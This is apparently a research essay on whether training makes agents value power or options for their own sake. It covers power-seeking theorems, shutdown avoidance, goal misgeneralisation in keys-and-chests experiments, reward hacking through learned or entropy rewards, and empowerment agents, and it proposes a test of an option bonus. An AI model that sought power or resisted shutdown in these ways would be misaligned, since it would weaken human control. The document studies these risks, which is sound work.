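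A reward function can include scruples of this kind, but the count gives equal weight to rearrangements that assign high reward to robbery and low reward to honesty. Thorstad calls such rearrangements "motivationally inert", since an agent acts on the values it has, and good training may make the alternatives remote. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, but warn that rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find.

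Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how one divides the world into states. If "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave, replaces the shutdown state, most reward functions favour going in. In the example building, putting ten cupboards behind the shutdown door would make it the best door ten times in thirteen. If agents behaved this way, designers could solve the problem by adding cupboards. If a sensible agent would regard all the cupboards as much the same, counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour. An agent that wants only B would ignore the cupboards however many there were, whereas one with a large bonus for every reachable room might go in and stay.

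It remains uncertain whether these models describe trained networks. Turner and Tadepalli note that reward changes a network during training but doesn't ensure that the trained network pursues reward in new situations. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override as a cost to an agent whatever its goal, accepts that the theorems hold under their assumptions but leaves open whether today's most advanced systems represent shutdown as a cost at all.

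## How training could turn a means into an end

An agent may at first go to the hub only to reach B and C, and later go there even when its goal is A. Several features of training could cause this change, but each works only under particular conditions, and ordinary training also contains pressures against it.

### Reinforcement across many tasks

Turner argues that AI systems may come to seek power for its own sake because of how people will train them. People will train systems to finish tasks reliably without supervision, and training strengthens whatever behaviour finishes tasks. Many tasks require some form of power, such as money, access or computing time, so systems will gain power to finish them, and training will repeatedly reinforce that behaviour. Turner concludes there is a decent chance that the reinforced parts of the network will favour power for the system's own sake, and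 not only for the user's benefit.

The last step is the weakest because reinforcement acts on what the agent did, and the agent would take the hub door whether its motive was to reach B or to have many exits available. Turner accepts that rewarding this action could strengthen either motive.

A small model shows when the step would hold. Suppose the hub is sometimes behind the left door and sometimes behind the right, so that the agent can't simply learn to turn left. Its network can tell which door leads to more rooms, and its preference for that door is

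preference = u + v_g,

where u applies whatever the goal is and v_g applies only when the goal is g. The agent takes the more open door with probability 1/(1 + e^(−preference)). Everything starts at 0. When the goal is B, a successful trip through the hub raises u and v_B by the same amount, and a trip for C does the same for u and v_C. When the goal is A, both doors pay equally, so on average nothing changes.

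The shared part u therefore grows twice as fast as v_B. When the agent takes the hub door 99% of the time with goal B, its preference for that door is about 4.6, of which u makes up 3.1. With goal A, it takes the hub door 96% of the time, although doing so never earned more reward for that goal. If somebody then lengthened the route through the hub, the agent would at first keep using it just as often.

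This result depends on the shared part, because a network with a separate preference for each goal would still choose evenly when the goal was A. It also depends on the cue. If the hub door were always green, u might attach to green doors, and the agent would not care how many rooms were behind them.

Turner predicts that autonomous systems should be easier to steer towards seeking power than towards other goals, and that in unfamiliar situations they should seek power in ways that don't seem to belong to any larger plan. These predictions, which Turner admits are imprecise, fit an instrumental motive as well as an intrinsic one. When future work is unpredictable, reserving some spare computing time is prudent, just as people buy insurance without knowing which accident they will have. A sharper prediction would concern a system that has exact information about how much computing its final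 job needs, and can reserve more only by doing that job less well.

### Learned value in place of reward

Many learning algorithms reinforce an action before any reward arrives. In an actor-critic method, one part of the agent (the actor) chooses actions, and another part (the critic) estimates the value V of each state. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, the algorithm calculates an error:

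δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

The survey *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice* explains that a positive error δ makes the actor more likely to repeat the action, and a negative error makes it less likely. Suppose the goal is B, γ = 0.9, and the critic has learned that the hub is worth 1 but still values the start room at 0. Walking into the hub earns no reward, but δ is 0.9, so arriving there reinforces the choice of door much as a reward would.

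This effect normally fades. Once the critic has learned that the start room is worth 0.9, δ is 0. If the rooms stop giving reward, the hub's value also falls. With a learning rate of 0.1, it drops below a tenth of its old level after 22 unrewarded visits. *Value Internalization* (2024), a paper on learning from social reward, describes this as a general problem for systems that learn from reinforcement, since behaviour soon dies out when the reward for it disappears. But the hub's value can fall only while the agent is still learning. If its designers fix the network's weights before using it, the hub keeps whatever value it had.

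A critic that doesn't receive the goal can do more lasting damage, even when the actor does receive it. Averaged over goals A, B and C, the hub is worth 1 and the corridor 1/3, the same as the fraction of goals reachable from each. If the actor has chosen each door equally often, the start room is worth 0.6. Entering the hub then gives an error of 0.9 − 0.6 = +0.3, and entering the corridor gives 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3. These errors are the same for every goal, so training teaches the actor to avoid the corridor even when the goal is A.

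The actor does get a positive error of 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 when it goes from the corridor into A. Over the whole episode, the discounted errors add up to 0.3 whichever door it takes. But this simple algorithm updates the choice of door using only the error that immediately follows it. An algorithm that used the total for the episode would not favour the hub, and neither would one whose critic received the goal, as critics in goal-conditioned agents normally do.

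### Rewards that already contain value

Marklund and colleagues study a more direct route, in which the agent's reward already contains the mixture. In their three-state example, the agent passes through the intermediate state (reward −1) to the goal (reward M), then returns to a common state (reward 0), where each attempt to leave succeeds with probability ε.

With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, one round takes 17 steps on average, 15 in the common state and one in each of the other two. The best policy repeats this round indefinitely, for an average reward of (20 − 1)/17 ≈ 1.12 per step. Relative to the common state, the intermediate state has a value of about 16.8 and the goal 18.9. Most of the intermediate state's value comes from its position after the long wait and just before the goal.

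When the faulty reward, or proxy, gives the value a weight of β, the averages per step are:

| β | Going round | Staying in the intermediate state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.12 | −1 |
| 0.1 | 1.22 | 0.78 |
| 0.2 | 1.31 | 2.55 |

The policy that maximizes the proxy changes at β ≈ 0.13. Above that point, the agent stays in the intermediate state permanently, and its true average reward falls from 1.12 to −1.

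Such mixtures can arise when designers learn a reward function from people's choices. In the usual method, people compare pairs of short clips of behaviour, and an algorithm looks for a reward function whose totals over the clips explain the choices. But people also care about what will happen after a clip ends. Marklund and colleagues therefore assume that a person judges a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of its last state. They prove that if each comparison is between two single moves from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, the usual method recovers the value function up to a constant, which is the case β = 1. With ε = 1/15, any M above about 1.08 then produces the worst policy. Longer clips give a mixture of reward and value.

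Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to cross a ladder to get a key. The learned reward function rewarded the agent for reaching the top rung, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. The same mechanism could keep an agent running even when people want it to shut down. If the learned reward function also rewards steps towards shutdown, the agent may keep repeating those steps to collect more reward.

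In these examples, the agent becomes attached to one particular means, such as a ladder. A single reward model can learn to reward optionality itself when it is trained on the choices of people with different goals. Suppose equally many people want A, B and C, and each compares a step into the hub with a step into the corridor. In the logistic model that Marklund and colleagues use, a person who wants B or C picks the hub with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73, and one who wants A picks it half the time. Overall, people pick the hub in 65% of the comparisons. A reward model trained without information about each person's goal will fit these choices by giving the hub about 0.64 more reward than the corridor, even though nobody in the group values the hub for itself.

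It is possible to reward progress without this side effect. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, build on an older result that adding

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward leaves the best policies unchanged, where Φ can be any function of the state as long as it is 0 at the end of the episode. Suppose Φ is 1 in the hub. A plain bonus of 1 would pay the agent on every step it waited there, but F pays 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 for each such step. Over a whole episode, the discounted payments cancel except for −Φ in the first state, which the agent can't influence. The critic's error has the same form, with V in place of Φ. Forbes and colleagues extend the result to bonuses that depend on the agent's history, such as rewards for novelty. The proxy of Marklund and colleagues lacks the subtraction, so the agent can collect the same value again and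 again.

Even a badly mixed reward is part of the agent's training, and not necessarily what the agent itself pursues. An agent that waits on the ladder may have learned to pursue whatever the reward function rewards, or it may have learned to stand on that rung. To acquire an option bonus of its own, it would have to detect that many goals are attainable from the rewarded states and favour new states that share this property. The reward model in the building makes such learning possible, especially if the layout changes often, but the theorems don't show that it happens.

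### Bonuses for acting at random

In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, designers reward the agent for being unpredictable as well as for succeeding. The entropy H of a policy in a state measures how random its choice of action is there, and the agent maximises the discounted sum of r + αH, where the weight α is called the temperature. This encourages exploration and makes the agent more robust to disturbances. When a state offers a limited number of actions, each with an entropy-regularised value q, the value of the state is

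V = α · ln Σ exp(q/α).

*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as a smoothed maximum that approaches the ordinary maximum as α goes to 0.

Suppose the goal is A, α = 0.5 and there is no discounting. In the hub, the door to A has q = 1 and the doors to B and C have q = 0, so the hub's value is 0.5 · ln(e² + 2) ≈ 1.12. The corridor has only the door to A, so its value is 1. The agent therefore prefers the hub, choosing it 56% of the time, even though it would do its task better in the corridor. In the hub, it enters A only 79% of the time, but the bonus for randomness is 0.33, more than the 0.21 it loses in reward. B and C make the hub more valuable even though they are useless to this agent. At α = 0.1, the hub's advantage shrinks from 0.12 to about nine millionths.

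The effect depends on where designers put the entropy term. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) distinguishes an entropy reward, which counts future randomness as part of a state's value, from an entropy cost, which only keeps the current choice from becoming too predictable. With an entropy cost alone, the agent in the hub still enters A 79% of the time, but its randomness adds nothing to the hub's value. The hub is then worth 0.79 and the corridor 1, so the agent chooses the hub only 40% of the time.

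In an experiment by Yu and colleagues, an agent had to walk along a chain of five positions, losing 0.05 on each step until it reached the end. With a temperature of 0.2, acting at random earned an entropy bonus of about 0.14 per step. Because the bonuses stopped when the episode ended, the agent could earn more by not finishing, and it hardly ever finished. A version without the entropy bonus learned the task well. In another test, a simulated two-legged robot did the splits and stayed on the ground, collecting bonuses instead of walking. Letting the algorithm lower the temperature during training eventually solved the chain task, but learning took longer.

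Freedom to act at random is different from optionality. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives an example in which an agent chooses between a good state and a bad one. In the good state, a tenth of the possible actions lead to a reward of 1 and the rest to −20. In the bad state, every action leads to a reward of −1. At a temperature of 1, moving to the bad state has a higher value than moving to the good one (−0.304 versus −0.603), because an agent in the bad state can act as randomly as it likes without lowering its reward. Soft actor-critic, a popular maximum-entropy method, learned to choose the bad state, where the agent has no influence over what happens. PPO, another standard method, run here without an entropy bonus, chose the good state. Zhang and colleagues found similar failures in simulated vehicles and drones that needed precise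 control, though the entropy bonus helped in tasks where PPO got stuck.

Duplicate actions cause the same confusion. If the corridor had three doors that all led to A, its value at a temperature of 0.5 would be 0.5 · ln(3e²) ≈ 1.55, well above the hub's 1.12. *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proposes rewarding the randomness of the next state instead of the action, so the extra doors would add nothing to the corridor's bonus. That bonus comes closer to rewarding optionality, so it also carries more risk of training the agent to value optionality for its own sake.

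Entropy rewards require the fewest assumptions of these pressures because they are part of the values that the agent acts on. But designers choose them and can remove them, and they produce a preference for loosely controlled states, which may lead to many other states or to none.

### Saving on computation

Planning a route for every goal takes computation. Suppose the rooms in a large building have about ten doors each and the goal is six moves away. An agent that compares all the routes has to consider about a million, while one that heads for the room with the most exits until it sees its goal looks at only about sixty doors in six moves. If that rule of thumb works often enough, an agent with limited time might do well to store it and stop planning.

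An agent can keep a stored preference after it stops being useful. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) draws on psychology to distinguish habits, which link a situation directly to a response, from goal-directed control, which evaluates consequences. After long training, habits often persist when the outcome loses its value, whereas an animal under goal-directed control stops seeking food when it isn't hungry. An agent could likewise keep heading for open rooms out of habit, even when it has time to plan and knows that the extra exits are no use to it.

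However, the agent saves computation only if open states are easy to recognise. Calculating a state's average value V̄ exactly requires its value for every goal, which takes more computation than finding its value for the current goal alone. A simpler measure, such as the number of doors, would take less computation but measure optionality less accurately.

Penalising the use of information about the goal only slightly favours an agent that always takes the hub door. *InfoBot* (2019) describes a training method that penalises the information an agent's actions carry about its goal, given its current state. An agent that always takes the hub door needs no goal information at the start, whereas one that takes the corridor for A and the hub for B and C needs 0.92 bits. But once in the hub, the first agent must tell three goals apart, which takes 1.58 bits. The second must tell only B from C,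 which takes 1 bit in two-thirds of episodes, or 0.67 bits on average. Both agents therefore use 1.58 bits in total. Always going to the hub only delays the penalty, which lowers its discounted value by about 6% when γ = 0.9.

Designers can also let the agent decide when extra information is worth getting, as in *The Variational Bandwidth Bottleneck* (2020). The agent could then act from habit where the goal makes no difference and check the goal where it does. Limited computation therefore favours a stored preference for options only when looking ahead is computationally demanding, a sign of openness is easy to compute, and checking the goal in time to correct the habit isn't worthwhile.

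### Pressures in the other direction

An agent is less likely to develop a general preference for optionality if it knows its goal from the start of training. When it learns its goal only after choosing a door, it can base the choice only on how many rooms each door leaves open. In the model with u and v_g, all of the reinforcement then goes to u. An agent that has learned to take the hub door 99% of the time will still do so at the same rate if it is later told at the start that its goal is A. When the agent knows its goal during training, v_g gets some of the reinforcement, but the earlier 96% result shows that this alone isn't enough to prevent the preference.

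Training can correct an agent's preference for useless options if they reduce its reward. Suppose an extra passage makes the route through the hub one move longer. With γ = 0.9, the agent earns 0.81 by going through the hub for any goal, while the corridor earns it 0.9 for A and nothing for B or C. The hub is now the wrong choice for A, but choosing it loses only 0.09 there and gains 0.81 for each of the other goals. Early in training, when the agent still chooses each door equally often, its preference for the hub therefore grows even for A, at about 60% of the rate for B. Training corrects this later, when the agent has little left to learn about B and C, so the wrong preference remains if training stops before then.

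The correction may also be narrow. Suppose training continues until the agent takes the corridor 99% of the time for A and the hub 99% of the time for B and C. The shared part u is still about 1.15, but a large negative v_A outweighs it when the goal is A. If the builders add a room D that the agent can reach from both the hub and the corridor, it will at first take the longer way through the hub 76% of the time, because it has learned an exception for A rather than a general rule to ignore spare options. If equal numbers of training goals had favoured the more open and less open doors, to the same degree, u would have ended at 0.

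If an agent's actions depend strongly on its goal, this also works against a general preference. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, show how training can weaken that dependence. Their agents learned from recorded behaviour, with states reached later in each recording serving as goals. A distant goal often gives little information about the next action. For example, a robot that has to put three cubes in place can do so in six orders, so the final arrangement doesn't determine which cube it should pick up first.

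Zhou and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions about the data, a future state never gives more information about the current action as that state gets further away. They also bound the average squared difference between a trained policy and one that ignores the goal. The bound is small when the goal gives little information about the action and the available actions differ little in value. Discounting shrinks those differences for distant goals. With γ = 0.9, for example, a goal 50 moves away has a value of less than 0.006 whatever the agent does next.

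One experiment tested whether training on distant goals also affects behaviour towards near ones. Its agents had a perfect planner that supplied only nearby subgoals. Agents that had learned by imitation did much worse if their training goals had been further away, even though all agents were tested with subgoals at the same distance. Agents trained by reinforcement learning were less affected. In both groups, training on distant goals made actions depend less on the goal and more on the current state. Mixing unrelated states into the training goals had a similar effect.

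Training one agent to imitate a second partly reversed this. The second agent had trained only on nearby goals, and the first learned to imitate how its actions responded to changes in the state. The first agent's actions then became more sensitive to the goal as well, and its success rate on a group of tasks with three cubes rose from 4% to 30%.

Zhou and colleagues didn't measure whether their less sensitive agents favoured open states. An agent that ignores its goal might instead copy the most common action in its data. But if most recorded routes run through junctions, that action will often be to head for one. Weak conditioning on the goal would then produce some of the same behaviour as an option bonus, and strong conditioning would reduce it.

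### What reward can and cannot correct

In the original building, an agent with an option bonus and one without can go through the same doors and earn the same rewards. A learning algorithm that uses only actions and rewards then has no evidence for favouring either agent, however long training lasts. Training can distinguish them only if it includes tasks in which the route that keeps more options open is worse for the current goal.

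The amount of reward lost by taking a detour determines which bonuses training can detect. With the extra passage and γ = 0.9, the state behind the hub door is worth 0.9 for A and the corridor is worth 1. The agent can reach all the goals through the hub but only 1/3 of them from the corridor. The agent with the bonus makes a mistake only if w · 2/3 is more than 0.1, so any w below 0.15 leaves its rewards perfect. In general, if a detour loses c in reward and raises the share of reachable goals by d, training can detect only bonuses above c/d. If γ is 0.99, the loss is 0.01 and the threshold falls to 0.015, but each mistake loses only about a hundredth of the agent's reward, which gives training little to learn from. Detours that lose more reward correct large bonuses quickly, but training still needs detours that lose little to correct the small bonuses that remain.

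The extra options must also have no benefit. Suppose the agent's goal sometimes changes from A to B after it has chosen a door. With γ = 0.9, the longer route through the hub earns 0.81 either way, because it leads to both rooms, while the corridor earns 0.9 only if the goal stays the same. If the goal changes in more than one episode in ten, the hub is the better choice even for an agent with no bonus. Training then rewards the detour equally whether an agent takes it because the goal may change or because the agent favours open rooms.

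## Training experiments with small agents

In some experiments, small simulated agents have come to pursue means, such as boxes and keys, as ends. Some of these experiments rewarded the agents directly for the means. Only experiments with no such reward can show that training turned a means into an end without a designer's help.

### Rewarding the means

Designers sometimes get better results by rewarding a means than by rewarding only the end. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, searched for the reward functions that made simulated animals eat the most. They began with a fitness measure, which scores everything an agent does in its lifetime and here simply counts meals. The agent learns from a separate reward function r, and the search looks for

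r* = the r that maximises E[fitness(h)],

where h is the life history of an agent that learns from r in a randomly chosen environment. One candidate pays only for meals, so the best reward function can't do worse than that.

In the first experiment, the agent lived in four connected rooms with a box in two of the four corners. A closed box always held food, but the food escaped unless the agent ate it on the step after opening the box. An open box closed again with probability 0.1 on each step. The boxes stayed in place throughout an agent's life but moved between lives. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, each of which assigned numbers to combinations of hunger and the state of the boxes. For lives of 10,000 steps, the winners were:

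| Situation | Best reward function | Best one that pays only for meals |
|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, no box half-open | −0.01 to −0.05 | −0.005 |

The best reward function rewarded agents for opening a box before they had eaten anything. Agents that learned from this kind of reward function ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both, while agents rewarded only for meals mostly waited beside one box. Some other reward functions made agents keep both boxes open even more often, but those agents missed meals.

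In a second version, the boxes were empty for the first half of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function gave −0.01 when a hungry agent had a box half-open and −0.05 otherwise. This small difference was enough to make agents practise opening empty boxes, so they had already learned how to open them when the food arrived.

The largest gain came in another environment, where a worm lay at the end of one of three corridors. The agent couldn't see the worm until reaching it, and after each meal a new worm appeared in one of the other two corridors. Singh and colleagues rewarded a mixture of eating and variety. The variety term was 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. The best mixture gave eating a weight of 0.147 and variety 0.989. Agents with this reward ate about 409 worms in 10,000 steps. Agents that moved at random ate about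 61, and agents rewarded only for eating ate about one.

The agents that earned reward only for eating did so badly because they planned as if their current observation were a complete description of the world, so they expected to find food where they had found it before. The variety term kept agents moving despite this mistake. In the experiment with the boxes, the agents were limited by their short lives, which left little time to learn the route. Singh and colleagues point out that an agent with enough time, a suitable learning algorithm and an accurate representation of a stable environment could learn the best behaviour from meals alone. Potential-based shaping, which rewards progress without changing the best policy, wouldn't have helped the worm-eaters, because the best policy under their faulty model was the one that got them stuck.

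This search selected reward functions, whereas in ordinary training designers fix the reward and the algorithm adjusts the policy. The agents opened empty boxes because their reward function rewarded them for it, so their behavior doesn't show that an agent rewarded only for meals would come to value opening boxes. The result would apply more directly to a policy that kept learning after training from a signal inside its own network, because training could shape that signal much as the search shaped r.

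The winning reward functions did not contain an option bonus either. One rewarded opening boxes, and the other rewarded doing something different, even though every square offered the same four movements. Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in how directly the rewarded behaviour contributes to fitness. That is a claim about where rewards come from, but if food never returned, an agent that kept opening boxes would still value something that served no current goal.

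Rewarding a means can also make an agent neglect the end. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026), agents had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Metoyer gave them three artificial needs, which they could relieve by picking up objects, opening doors and reaching new views. The reward was the reduction in the sum of the squared needs. When the needs grew slowly, all 20 training runs solved the task, compared with 11 of 20 with the task reward alone. Agents whose needs didn't grow learned about as fast, which suggests that the benefit came from rewarding each step towards the goal once.

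When the needs grew about five times faster, 18 of 20 runs ended with agents repeating rewarded actions, such as dropping the key and picking it up again. At a still faster rate, agents that did this spent about half or more of their actions picking things up and dropping them. They had learned a poor strategy rather than a loophole that maximised their reward, since their other two needs stayed almost at the maximum and their total bonus was negative.

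The attachment also depended on whether the algorithm rescaled its learning signal in each batch. At one growth rate, 9 of 20 runs showed the attachment with rescaling, and none did without it. In a second environment, agents picked up the key repeatedly early in training, but almost all had stopped by the end. Results from a single algorithm or a few runs could therefore be misleading.

### Collecting keys without a reward for keys

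The keys-and-chests experiment bears more directly on whether a means can become an end, because the agents earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up one key. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained the agents in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested them in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

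The agents collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless and the detours delayed their reward. Some also tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what the agent was carrying. Langosco and colleagues say the agents learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. This worked well in training because keys were scarce. The agents also picked up keys more often than they opened chests, which may have made collecting keys easier to learn.

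Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, investigated whether a different way of choosing training levels could prevent this. They define the regret of a policy π in a level θ as

regret(π, θ) = best achievable value in θ − value of π in θ.

Standard training maximises average value over a fixed mixture of levels, so an agent that collects every key loses little if surplus keys are rare. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, with values between 0 and 1, training that stops within ε of the best average can yield a policy that fully pursues the wrong goal if the levels that expose it make up at most a fraction ε of the mixture. Minimax-regret training instead searches for the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable value and aims to minimise the largest shortfall. If the largest shortfall is within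 ε of its minimum, the agent will be within ε of the best achievable value on any mixture of those levels.

The usual levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the exposing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. An episode ended when the agent had opened as many chests as the keys allowed, or after 128 steps. With standard training, agents kept collecting too many keys until the exposing levels made up about 10% of the training levels. The most advanced minimax-regret method tested, which also edited levels to make new ones, largely prevented the problem even when only one level in 100,000 was exposing.

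That success required the algorithm to know the best achievable score in each level. When it had to estimate that score from the agent's own best results, it did worse than standard training. An agent rarely achieves a high score by chance in a level with only three chests, so the estimate was often too low and the agent appeared to be doing better than it was.

Even perfect minimax-regret training would leave some attachments. The discount factor in these experiments was 0.999, so a ten-step detour for a useless key lowers the value of the next chest by only about 1%. A longer detour can make the agent run out of time and miss a chest entirely. Training that prioritizes high regret targets the detours that lose the most reward first, and the theorem permits any drive whose detours lose less than ε. A search for high regret would also not favor the original example building, because an option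 bonus never loses reward there.

### What the surplus keys show

The agents found routes to keys in new mazes, so they had learned more than a fixed sequence of movements. They might have had a drive for keys, or a simple habit of heading for the nearest one. They had little reason to learn when to stop collecting keys, because every key they could pick up in training was useful.

A drive for options explains the behaviour less well. If three chests remain and the agent already has three keys, a fourth key won't let it open any more chests. An agent that valued only the number of chests it could open would therefore stop at three. Collecting all the keys is evidence against a drive that tracks options accurately, though not against a rough one that uses the number of keys to estimate how much the agent can do. Chasing pictures of keys is stronger evidence that the agents were responding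 to how keys look, since the pictures couldn't open anything.

The agent's value estimates might not show what it is pursuing. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in CoinRun with the coin always beside the end wall. The critic, which estimates value, gave the highest value to positions next to the wall, with or without a coin. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor, which chooses actions, walked straight through it all 114 times it got there. The actor and critic had therefore learned different things. Likewise, a critic that gave higher values to states with more keys would not prove that the actor was pursuing keys.

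A better test would use a resource that never opened anything in training. Suppose each maze comes with a list of which coloured card opens which door. During training, the list changes from maze to maze, but blue cards never open anything. In the test, the list shows that blue cards open side rooms, while the agent still has to open a chest for which it already has the key. An agent with a drive for keys or a habit of collecting them would ignore the blue cards. An agent with a general drive for options would make a detour to collect the cards.

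Without the list, an agent might ignore the cards simply because it had no information about their new use. The experimenter would also need to check that the agent collects blue cards when its task requires them. The opposite test would list keys as useless and see whether the agent still collects them. Researchers can also test language models this way.

### Agents designed to seek options

Some agents are designed to pursue options, so they show what such a drive looks like without anyone having to infer it from behaviour. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, put agents that maximise empowerment in a block world inspired by Minecraft. Before each move, the agent simulates 1,000 random sequences of 15 further actions from the state that each available action would produce. It counts the different locations where those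 sequences end and chooses the action with the highest count. The logarithm of this count estimates the state's empowerment.

The agents had no task, and their behaviour depended on their bodies. One that could climb one block at a time dug down and used the blocks to build staircases. One that could fly removed blocks, which were only obstacles to it. One that could neither climb nor fly usually stayed on the surface, because it couldn't get back up after digging. Its estimate of its options still included the places it could reach by digging, so it kept options available that it never used.

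In another world, a stream of lava separated the agent from a larger area. The agent usually picked up a block, placed it over the stream and crossed. It planned only to maximise empowerment after its next action, but each step of building the bridge increased the number of places it could reach. It also avoided the lava, even though dying carried no penalty, because a dead agent can reach only one location and so has an empowerment of log 1 = 0.

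These agents had an exact model of their world and didn't have to learn it. Their behaviour is a useful comparison because it changed with their abilities. An agent with a habit of building stairs might keep building them once it could fly, while an empowerment maximiser would start clearing blocks away.

An agent can also be drawn to using its options, not just to having them. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, studied agents that maximise the expected discounted sum of

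α · H(action | state) + β · H(next state | state, action),

where H is entropy and the weights α and β set how much the agent favours varied actions and unpredictable outcomes. With β = 0, this is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning without any task reward.

In a four-room world where moving required food, these agents wandered through all the rooms when they had plenty of energy and went straight to food when they were running low. Empowerment maximisers in the same world moved between the middle of a room and the food. In another test, the agent was a mouse that had to get past a cat to reach food. It lured the cat around an obstacle, going clockwise about as often as anticlockwise. An agent rewarded for staying alive mostly went one way, clockwise in up to 90% of cases.

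The two objectives also lead to different behaviour at the hub. Suppose the agent has no task, can wait in the hub, and can do nothing further once it enters A, B or C. An empowerment maximiser stays in the hub forever. With γ = 0.9, α = 1 and β = 0, an agent that maximises action entropy has about a 23% chance of leaving the hub on each turn. Both agents prefer the hub to the corridor, so a test that detects only agents that never leave the hub would miss the action-entropy maximiser's drive.

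Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also gave an agent control of a fence that could confine a randomly moving pet. With β = 0, the fence was open about half the time. With α = β = 1, the agent left it open almost all the time, because the pet's position was part of the state and a free pet made the next state less predictable. A drive for varied outcomes can therefore make an agent increase someone else's freedom, but only if that freedom adds to the variety the agent values.

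Another possible objective rewards an agent for the tasks it could still do after finishing its current one. Suppose the agent in the building earns 1 for entering its goal room, plus w times the share of rooms it can still reach when the episode ends. Ignoring discounting, it earns 1 + w/3 by finishing in A and w by waiting in the hub, so it leaves its task undone if w is above 1.5. If all the doors opened both ways, the bonus would be the same everywhere and the agent would do its task normally. But if a caretaker were about to lock room C permanently, the agent would give up as much as w/3 in reward to prevent it, even if it had no task there.

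### A direct test of the hub

None of the experiments above trained an agent on many goals for which a hub was usually useful and then gave it a known goal for which the hub was useless. Abdel Sadek and colleagues came closest by varying how often training included levels where surplus keys were a waste of time. A direct test could vary how often training includes levels where open rooms are a waste of time.

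The agent would receive a floor plan and a goal at the start of every episode, and the goal would never change. One door would lead to a hub and the other to a corridor, with the side, colour and layout varying at random. Two groups of agents would train on the same mixture of goals, using the same networks and the same amount of experience:

- **No penalty for useless options.** When the goal lies behind both doors, the two routes are equally long. Choosing the hub never loses reward.
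- **A penalty for useless options.** In some of those episodes, the route through the hub is longer, by anything from one move to twenty. Choosing it then loses reward.

Both groups would also train on buildings where the two doors lead to the same number of rooms but one route is longer. Otherwise, agents trained without the penalty might take detours in the test only because they had never learned to choose the shorter route.

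After training, the experimenters would fix the networks' weights and test the agents in new buildings. The goal would lie behind both doors, with a longer route through the hub. Two quantities should vary independently: the reward c that the detour loses, and the increase d in the share of rooms the agent can reach. The experimenters could then fit the agent's choices to

log-odds of choosing the hub = (b + w · d − c) / τ,

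where b is a constant preference for hubs, w is the weight of the option bonus and τ measures how random the choices are.

For example, suppose a building has three rooms and γ = 0.99. The corridor leads to one room, and the hub leads to either two or three. Suppose an agent will take a detour of up to about five moves to reach a hub with two rooms and about ten to reach a hub with three. Those detours reduce its reward by about 0.05 and 0.10, so w is about 0.15 and b is about 0. If the agent instead accepts up to ten extra moves in both cases, w is 0 and b is about 0.10, which means it favors hubs regardless of how many rooms they lead to.

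The experiment should vary the number of doors separately from the number of rooms, to distinguish a preference for doors from a preference for reachable goals. Adding unfamiliar kinds of rooms to the test would show whether agents trained with the penalty had learned a general rule or only exceptions for particular goals.

To check the method, the experimenters could train some agents with an explicit reward for the share of rooms they can reach, and see whether the test detects it. They could also train agents on goals for which the door leading to more rooms is no more likely to be the right one. If those agents favour hubs too, the preference comes from something other than the usefulness of hubs in training, such as the design of the network.

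Each group would need many independent runs. In Metoyer's experiments, the difference between 9 runs in 20 and none in 20 was very unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.0006), but Metoyer could easily have missed it with only two or three runs per group. It would also help to vary the share of penalised episodes, for instance from 0.1% to 10%, because rare penalties may not be enough to correct the preference.

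A clearly positive w without the penalty and a w near zero with it would be good evidence that training can turn a useful means into a drive for options, and that suitable tasks can prevent this. A positive b with w near zero would point to a habit or an attachment to hubs. If w and b were near zero in both groups, the agents would have learned to use hubs only when their goals required it. That would count against the idea that training on many goals is enough to create the drive, at least in agents of this size. The most worrying result would be a positive w in both groups, because penalising useless options in training would not have removed the preference in new buildings.

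## Looking inside trained networks

The hub experiment would estimate an option bonus from an agent's choices alone. Researchers with access to the agent's network can also look inside it for information about optionality. If they find any, they can change it without changing the building and see whether the agent picks a different door.

### Training and checking a probe

A network turns what the agent observes into successive layers of numbers, called activations. To train a probe for optionality, researchers show the agent many buildings, record the activations a of one layer, and work out from each floor plan what share of the rooms the agent can reach. They then fit

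estimated share = p · a + k,

where p is a list of weights, one per activation, and k is a constant. A linear probe like this one can only weigh and add, so it has little capacity to work out the answer by itself.

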